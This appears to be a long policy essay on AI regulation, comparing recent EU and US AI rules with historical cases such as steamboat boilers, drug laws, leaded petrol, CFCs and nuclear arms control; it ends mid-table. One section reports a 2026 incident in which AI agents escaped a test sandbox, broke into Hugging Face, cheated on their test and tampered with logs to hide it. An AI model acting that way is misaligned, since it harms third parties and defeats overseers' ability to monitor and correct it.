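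In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The US government and American technology companies were also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The companies' complaint was reasonable, because the bodies writing the technical standards had fallen behind, and companies can't easily comply with the rules until those standards are finished.

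On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the completion of the standards, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. More than 100 civil-society groups opposed the wider package of changes as a retreat from existing protections. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed instead on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

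Having many veto players should protect an existing law, since the Parliament and a large majority of member states must agree to change it. This gave the high-risk rules less protection because they had not yet started. Without an agreement, companies would have faced legal duties in August without the standards, and few politicians wanted the blame for that. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for containing frontier AI, survived. They began on schedule, a month after the companies asked for a pause.

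The three-year expiry date in the June American draft would also have changed who gains when a legislature stalls. If a later Congress did nothing, federal law would no longer require developers to publish safety plans, but states would regain the power to regulate how developers build models. Companies that wanted to keep the override of state law would have needed the House, 60 senators and the president to agree again.

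## How governments treated earlier disruptive technologies

Legislatures also delayed regulating earlier technologies, sometimes for longer. After a steamboat boiler explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, the US Congress took 14 years to pass its first boiler safety law and another 14 to pass an effective one.

### Steamboat boilers

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a pattern of explosions followed by bills. An explosion in 1824 led to a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill soon died. In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. A bill for federally funded inspections failed in 1832, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved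 a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.

Opponents of steamboat regulation, mostly Democrats, argued that the Constitution protected the owners' property. But Democratic presidents Andrew Jackson and Martin Van Buren supported legislation, and the Senate passed a bill in early 1838. That April, the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The House then passed the bill, and it became law in July.

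The 1838 law gave inspectors no standards to apply. The inspectors' only income was the $5 that a boat's owner paid for each inspection. As a result, many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also told courts to presume negligence when a boiler exploded, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the law reduced explosions.

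Congress passed the second law in 1852, after more disasters. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, puts the deaths at more than 700 in eight months. That may be too high, since Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 on the western rivers in all of 1852. The new law set up a federal inspection service at public expense. Inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year with water at one and a half times their working pressure. They could also license engineers and pilots.

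Many eastern shipowners opposed the 1852 law, but western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections, and some owners pushed for licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, because no owner could then undercut the others by hiring an unqualified engineer. In return, Congress also dropped the presumption of negligence against owners.

From 1853 to 1860, steamboat explosions per mile travelled were about 60% below what the earlier trend predicted. The law probably caused much of this improvement, though better water pumps had also spread just before it passed. Explosions per mile had already fallen by about four-fifths between the late 1820s and the late 1840s, but travel grew so fast that newspapers still reported many disasters.

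### Medicines

Under a 1906 law, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted more power, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill in June 1933, but it took five years to pass. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that most of the public knew little or nothing about it. He blamed newspapers, which earned a lot from medicine advertisements. The New York Times apparently put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

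FDA officials couldn't legally spend public money on lobbying, so they exhibited products that the old law allowed. FDA's *Part II* lists an eyelash dye that blinded a woman and a tonic that contained radium. But nearly every House member's district had businesses that a new law would affect. Apple growers fought limits on pesticide residues, and the Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control over advertising. Cavers thought most of the industry expected some law to pass and wanted one that would reassure the public without changing much.

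In September 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and had tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for safety. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that more than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA staff recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons, but they had the authority to seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

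The deaths changed the bill's contents as well as its chances of passing. Cavers thought the disaster might have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions. So Congress added a requirement that companies give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The Federal Trade Commission kept control of advertising.

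The next major law began as an effort to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House didn't support it at first. Meanwhile, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey was refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative, because its maker had sent too little evidence that it was safe. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

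American newspapers paid little attention until July 1962, when Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post. President Kennedy signed a version of Kefauver's bill that October, though *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* notes that it no longer included the price controls. The law's most important new rule required companies to prove that a drug worked, although nobody had doubted that thalidomide worked as a sedative. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that the response went far beyond the case that prompted it.

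The 1962 law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, with little improvement in their quality. Other economists attributed part of that fall to causes that also affected countries without the law. If Peltzman was even partly right, some patients died waiting for drugs that would have helped them.

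### Leaded petrol

Researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered in December 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* describes an October 1922 letter in which a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. The surgeon general asked the chemical company DuPont, which was closely linked to GM, whether anyone had considered the danger. GM's Thomas Midgley replied that the danger had received serious thought but that nobody had done any experiments. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

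GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust fumes. At first the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions, but by late summer 1924 the contract let the Ethyl Corporation, a new company set up to sell the additive, veto anything the bureau wanted to publish.

That October, five workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, some after violent hallucinations. Another 35 of the plant's 49 workers fell seriously ill. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters to show that it was safe. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger to the public seemed remote.

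Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while the surgeon general held an inquiry. The companies argued that nothing else could prevent engine knocking, although GM's researchers had found other additives that did. In 1926 a committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that the danger might grow if many more people used leaded petrol, and it asked for further research at public expense. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. Congress didn't fund any research, so the industry paid for most of it over the next four decades.

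After the deaths in New Jersey, companies protected factory workers by sealing the machinery, and the problem seemed to be over. The larger danger was from car exhaust, which harmed everyone else slowly and invisibly. No doctor could point to a particular child and show that exhaust had damaged their brain.

Resistance to regulating leaded petrol weakened in the 1970s without a new disaster. Independent scientists had begun to measure the harm, and the carmakers' interests had changed. GM and Standard Oil had sold their stakes in Ethyl in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then forced carmakers to cut other pollution from exhausts. Lead ruined the catalytic converters they chose to do this, so GM, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed petrol stations to sell unleaded.

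In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1976 after Ethyl sued. By about 1990 the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than three-quarters.

### Textile machines in Britain

By 1780, British textile workers were asking Parliament to protect them from machines. Parliament refused, and in 1809 it repealed old laws that restricted machinery in the wool trade. From 1811, workers in the Midlands and the north of England broke into workshops at night and smashed machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Many of these Luddites did not object to machines as such. Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters had used them for generations and were angry about low pay and shoddy goods.

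The government sent about 12,000 soldiers. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the following January the authorities in York hanged 17 men.

In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that earlier rulers had often taken the workers' side. Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because it would turn her subjects into beggars. Cheaper stockings did little for a monarch, while unemployed workers might riot. Frey gives several reasons why this changed:

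- Competition between states grew, so a country that blocked machines risked losing trade, and the taxes that paid for its navy, to a rival.
- Manufacturers and merchants gained influence in Parliament.
- Craft guilds lost their grip as production moved to places they didn't control.

Most workers couldn't vote, so by 1812 the government could respond to their anger with troops. The workers were right to expect little benefit from the machines in their own lifetimes. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by about 46%, but real wages by only about 12%.

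American officials who warn about China cite foreign competition, as British ministers did when they argued against the Luddites. But today's workers can vote, and Frey thinks governments may again restrict technologies that replace large numbers of them.

### How the cases compare

| Technology | Who warned, and when | Who resisted | What broke the resistance | Years from warning to a law that worked | Did the first law work? |
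|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | Members of Congress, after an explosion in 1824 | Defenders of property rights; eastern shipowners | Repeated disasters; support from western owners | 28 | No |
| Medicines (US) | FDA officials and consumer writers, by 1933 | Drug makers, apple growers, newspapers | The elixir deaths, with a bill already pending | 5 | No; the 1906 law required no safety tests |
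| Leaded petrol (US) | Chemists and doctors, from 1922 | GM, DuPont and Standard Oil | Carmakers' need for unleaded fuel; independent research | 51 | No; the bans of the 1920s didn't last |
| Textile machines (Britain) | Workers, by 1780 | Manufacturers and Parliament | Nothing; Parliament never restricted the machines | None passed | Not applicable |

Parliament eventually restricted how mill owners treated children. Its first attempt, in 1802, relied on unpaid visitors appointed by local magistrates, and most mills ignored it. The Factory Act of 1833 worked better because it created professional, government-paid inspectors. The 1852 steamboat law succeeded with a similar change. Both cases give some support to Karpf's worry that evaluators inside AI companies can't stay independent without government backing.

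In the steamboat and petrol cases, part of the industry had also come to want at least some of the rules. The medicines bill passed without much industry support, but only after more than 100 people had died. All four disputes were domestic, so no government had to get a rival's agreement first, as governments did with limits on nuclear weapons.

### When rulers fear for their power

The Luddites lost their livelihoods but couldn't stop the machines. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that people who, like the Luddites, would lose only income are usually too weak to block a technology. A ruler strong enough to block it has little reason to, because the ruler can allow it and tax the gains.

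When a technology threatens a ruler's hold on power, the ruler may block it even if it would make the whole country richer. The technology's supporters might promise to compensate a ruler who steps aside, but nobody could make them pay afterwards, so the promise isn't credible.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that rulers are most likely to block a new technology when they are neither very secure nor facing intense political competition. For example, a ruler who collects 10 in taxes might be able to collect 15 with the technology, but only if he stays in power.

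| The ruler's position | Chance of losing power if the ruler blocks it | Chance if the ruler allows it | Expected taxes if blocked | Expected taxes if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0% | 10% | 10 | 13.5 |
| Insecure | 10% | 50% | 9 | 7.5 |
| Threatened by stronger rivals | 60% | 50% | 4 | 7.5 |

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that only insecure rulers block new technology. Their main examples are the emperors of Austria and Russia, who held back factories and railways in the early 19th century because they feared revolution. Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War to more industrial countries. Britain's landowners felt safer and let industry grow. Historians have to infer these motives, and a theory with three possible outcomes is easy to fit to past events. But Acemoglu and Robinson agree with Frey that rulers listened to displaced workers when those workers could threaten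 them.

If the argument applies to AI, job losses will move a government only when the people who lose their jobs can vote it out or make the country hard to govern. A government would have a stronger motive if it thought AI systems, or the companies that own them, might become more powerful than the state. China's strict control over what chatbots can tell its citizens is consistent with that motive. But a government with that fear might try to take control of the technology instead of making it safer, which wouldn't help people who fear the government.

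### Restrictions that later looked mistaken

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy, collected cases of resistance to new products in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He found that people often fight an innovation because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, but talk about dangers to health or morals instead.

One of Juma's clearest examples is margarine, a cheaper competitor to butter that American dairy farmers called unhealthy. Congress taxed it in 1886 and set a much higher tax on yellow margarine in 1902, and some states ordered sellers to dye it pink. The federal taxes lasted until 1950. Juma also notes that the Ottoman Empire had no Muslim-run press for Arabic script until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Religious authorities and scribes had reasons to dislike printing, though historians disagree about whether the sultans formally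 banned it.

Sincere concern about safety can produce bad rules too. A British law of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that frightened horses. The speed limits lasted until 1896, when other countries were already building cars.

These cases are a reason to be wary of rules that are hard to repeal. They also suggest that a restriction is more useful when people can satisfy it by making the technology safer. An owner could pass the 1852 boiler test by maintaining a sound boiler, but no margarine maker could escape the tax by making a healthier product. Researchers later found that the trans fats in many margarine brands cause heart disease. The tax did nothing to reveal this, whereas a duty to test products might have. An AI law that lets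 a developer proceed once it has shown that its safeguards work is closer to the boiler test, while an indefinite halt is closer to the margarine tax unless the law specifies what evidence would end it.

### Why some disasters lead to laws

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon divided policymaking into three mostly separate processes. Officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public moods change what politicians will support. A law becomes possible when all three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so an advocate needs a proposal ready before one opens. Kefauver, for example, already had his bill when he leaked the thalidomide story.

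A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that the effect of such events depended heavily on who was already organised. Earthquakes led to more serious debate about prevention than hurricanes did, largely because scientists and engineers had formed a community that pushed for it.

Birkland's oil spill case is especially relevant to AI. For about 14 years Congress failed to pass a general oil spill liability law, mainly because the House and Senate disagreed about whether it should override state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In August 1990 Congress passed a law that left states free to set stricter rules. The spill had made continued deadlock embarrassing enough that one side gave way, though it didn't settle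 the argument over state laws on its merits.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin note that scholars commonly say new regulation follows a tragedy. A list of famous laws exaggerates this pattern, because historians mostly write about the disasters that changed the law. The explosions of 1824 and 1830 are well known only because later ones led to laws. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, and Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law.

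To find out how often disasters produce laws, a researcher would have to start with a list of disasters and count how many were followed by laws. The rate would be lower than the cases in this section suggest. Juma's examples have a similar bias, because restrictions that quietly prevented harm are less interesting to write about.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days.

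Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, copies of its models that act on their own. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. They had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

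Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI published a technical report in August. The company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developers didn't intend, to solve hard tasks.

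The incident drew a great deal of attention. Within days, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies with interests to protect signed a letter urging the government not to ban models that anyone can download, although the models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. The FRONTIER Act and the bill for emergency shutdown powers also appeared that summer.

In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator wrote safety rules. ABC News reported both in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

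Josh Hawley held a Senate hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Senators also argued about whether safeguards would help China. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government would let AI agents operate without controls when it restricts the internet so severely.

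By early December Congress had passed no law in response. One likely reason is that the harm was small. Nobody died, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. After the elixir deaths, grieving parents wrote to the president, but the main victim of this incident was a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of.

Congress also had too many proposals and had not agreed on one. Audits, liability, shutdown powers and a pause each responded to a different lesson from the break-in. Outside tests before release, perhaps the most popular idea, might not have prevented the break-in, because it happened while OpenAI was testing models internally. The dispute over state laws was unresolved. The White House accord, signed the day before Hawley's hearing, also gave cautious members a reason to wait.

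Less than five months is also a short time for Congress. It acted about three months after both the Moselle explosion and the Washington Post's thalidomide story, but the Senate had already passed the steamboat bill before the explosion and had spent years on Kefauver's drug bill before the story. The elixir law took about eight months, and the Senate had passed an earlier version before anyone died. When OpenAI's models broke out, the main House proposal was a month-old draft that had already divided its natural supporters. The oil spill law faced a similar dispute over preemption and took 17 months. At that pace, Congress would pass an AI law in December 2027.

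## When rivals accepted limits on a technology

Congress could make American steamboats safer without any other country's agreement, but strict limits on frontier AI would be hard to sustain unless rival companies, and eventually China, accepted them too. Rivals have agreed to limit a technology before, though the most powerful usually gave up something they no longer much wanted or kept the part they valued most.

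### CFCs and the ozone layer

By the 1970s companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, because the gases were cheap and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

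DuPont, the American company that made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science and warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers moved faster than Congress, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). In 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and others followed. Federal agencies then phased out most uses in aerosols. European governments refused to do the same, so European chemical companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans while American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

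The pressure then eased. Scientists lowered their estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production by the end of the century. A 1990 amendment changed the cut to a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

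### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said that it had followed the science. In a 1986 statement, it said it had opposed new rules until then because ozone loss would be gradual and world production of CFCs wasn't growing. The second reason no longer held by the mid-1980s, when production was rising again and two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss. But researchers didn't establish that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole until just after the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont still didn't think the evidence justified deep cuts. Early in March 1988, its chairman said the company had no plans to stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that the company reversed its position within three weeks, after a scientific panel found that ozone had already thinned over parts of the United States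 and Europe.

Substitutes for CFCs made a phase-out possible but don't explain when DuPont accepted it. The company's chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, and it patented a process for making one of the main substitutes in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. The substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal.

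That price difference also gave DuPont a reason to want regulation. CFCs had become a barely profitable commodity, whereas only a few large companies could make the substitutes. European rivals suspected DuPont of having made a secret breakthrough. But Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the French producer Atochem, which was also well placed to make substitutes, opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Regulation also proved less profitable than DuPont had hoped. DuPont lost its most profitable CFC customers when electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, and Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices and restricted some of the substitutes.

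The fear of uneven national rules probably explains the timing best. In 1980 CFCs were not very profitable and DuPont already knew of substitutes, but it still helped organise a trade association to fight new federal limits because it had a good chance of winning. By 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, the industry's lobbyists thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had already seen what happened when only Americans stopped selling a product. A treaty would bind its European competitors too, and would probably require slower cuts than Congress or the Environmental Protection Agency might order. The science also mattered, partly because it made regulation likely. So did the potential profits from substitutes, but they depended on regulation to create a market.

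### How the trade ban changed countries' choices

DuPont's support helped bring the US government into the treaty. Other governments still had a reason to stay out, since a country could benefit from a healthier ozone layer while others paid for it. Scott Barrett, an economist who has spent much of his career studying why they joined anyway, told Gorecki (2019) that countries are bad at voluntary cooperation but good at coordination, where what each wants to do depends on what the others do. The Montreal Protocol turned a voluntary cooperation problem into a coordination problem by banning trade in CFCs between members and non-members. The treaty's *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme) gave members a year to ban imports from non-members.

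Suppose a country trades equally with 100 others, and losing its trade with any one of them costs it 1. Giving up CFCs costs it 30 more than it gains from the small improvement in the ozone layer that its own cuts produce. Without a trade ban it stays out however many others join. With the ban, members can't trade with outsiders:

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
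|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 + 80 = 110 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 50 |
| 65 | 30 + 35 = 65 | 65 |
| 80 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 80 |

This country wants to join only if more than 65 others have joined. If fewer than 50 have, the ban makes joining even less attractive than it would be without one, because members lose most of their trade. The negotiators dealt with this danger by having the treaty take effect only after countries that used at least two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it.

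A threat to cut off trade works only if others believe it, and it can be hard to believe because sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* argues that the threat was credible because of leakage. If members cut production while still trading freely, factories would move to non-members, so members had their own reason to block imports from them. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) adds that members never had to carry out the threat. When Russia seemed likely to miss its targets in the 1990s, an implied threat to restrict its trade was enough.

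Poorer countries objected that they hadn't caused the problem, since industrial countries used more than 80% of CFCs. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to pay poorer countries' costs of complying, and by July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion. Barrett thinks payments alone would have achieved little. The payments made it fair to threaten countries that might otherwise have lost by joining.

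He also doubts that many other treaties could copy this design. Nearly everything people make causes some greenhouse gas emissions, so a similar ban for climate change would have to cover most world trade and would do enormous damage to any country that imposed it.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy. An earlier American report had suggested that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous atomic plants. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the US promised to eliminate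 its stockpile once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, a ban on the bomb before serious talks about controls, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains. Either order required one side to trust the other. The Soviets might keep building a bomb in secret after the Americans disarmed, or the Americans might use inspections to learn where Soviet facilities were and then keep their monopoly. A UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto, and it soon failed.

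A better sequence might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviets, as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin didn't expect President Truman to give up American bombs either.

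The first important limit came in 1963, after the US and the Soviet Union had built large arsenals. Radioactive fallout from tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Negotiators had hoped to ban all tests, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The US wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered no more than three. So the US, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions without inspections.

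The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to keep testing nuclear weapons underground. To win over American military leaders, Kennedy promised them a vigorous underground programme, and the US carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign, and China kept testing in the open air until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

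The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) had a similar exception for the powerful. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The five didn't have to accept the same inspections, and they promised to negotiate about disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline. The treaty suited the United States and the Soviet Union because, despite their rivalry, both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, especially to West Germany.

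Many countries without nuclear weapons also had reason to accept an unequal bargain. A country that feared its neighbour's bomb more than it wanted its own was better off if neither had one. In 1963 Kennedy worried that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty explains only part of that difference, because American and Soviet protection, and American pressure on allies such as South Korea, also kept countries from building bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

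### Recombinant DNA

Scientists limited their own research in the 1970s, after learning to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments that worried it most. The closest precedent, according to Time's *Doomsday*, came in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that Germany might use.

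In February 1975, 134 scientists met at Asilomar in California and voted to continue the ban on the most dangerous experiments and to allow others with precautions matched to the risk. One precaution was to use bacteria so weakened that they would die almost at once outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biology, issued guidelines in 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a private company with no federal money could ignore them.

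The scientists had hoped their meeting would reassure the public, but Time reports that it led to alarming headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop Harvard's research. After a citizens' panel reviewed the matter, the city council let the research resume under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

Kennedy's 1977 bill would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Scientists lobbied hard against it. They argued that further research had found no sign of harm, and that the bill would create a costly bureaucracy to solve a problem that might not exist. They also persuaded New York's governor to veto a restrictive state bill, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return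 To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

Harvard did want a federal law that would override local rules, as some AI companies do now. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support for Paul Rogers's House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. Harley Staggers, who chaired the committee above Rogers's subcommittee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft another bill. Staggers and Rogers disliked each other, which also helped kill the legislation in the House, and Congress had passed no such law by the end of 1978.

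The scientists' self-restraint first created pressure for a law and then helped to prevent one. The scientists drew attention to the danger, which gave Kennedy an issue to take up. But because the NIH guidelines were already working, doubtful members of Congress could argue that a law was unnecessary. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies could have the same effect.

Congress was probably right to wait. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 onwards as evidence of safety accumulated. No known epidemic has come from the technique, so nobody learned how well the guidelines would have controlled a serious danger. Scientists could pause in 1974 because there was little money to be made from the technique yet. Genentech, the first major company built on it, was founded in 1976.

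### A ban without inspections

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The military had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were unreliable on a battlefield. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poor countries to copy, so the US had more to fear from their spread than it gained from owning them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons. It included no routine inspections. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons* notes that this was unusual for an arms control treaty. Some governments argued that a ban on biological weapons was impossible to verify anyway.

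The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and began a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at about the same time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Biopreparat, the network that ran much of the programme, employed around 60,000 people, according to the Atlantic Council. Officially, some of its laboratories developed vaccines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) says defectors later revealed that Biopreparat had turned smallpox and Marburg virus into weapons.

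Soviet leaders may have cheated partly because they expected the Americans to cheat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and thought the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. Inspectors might have corrected that mistake. Without them, even a government content with a ban could have feared being the only one to obey it.

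Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The US rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defence research.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Main actors | How easy it is to see | Substitutes | Commercial value | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
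| CFCs | A few large producers, many countries | Factories and trade are fairly visible | Several, at a higher price | Modest for producers | Weak until 1985, then strong |
| Nuclear weapons | Two superpowers, a few others | Open-air tests are obvious; underground tests and secret plants are harder | Allies' protection | None for the weapons; some for civilian power | Very strong |
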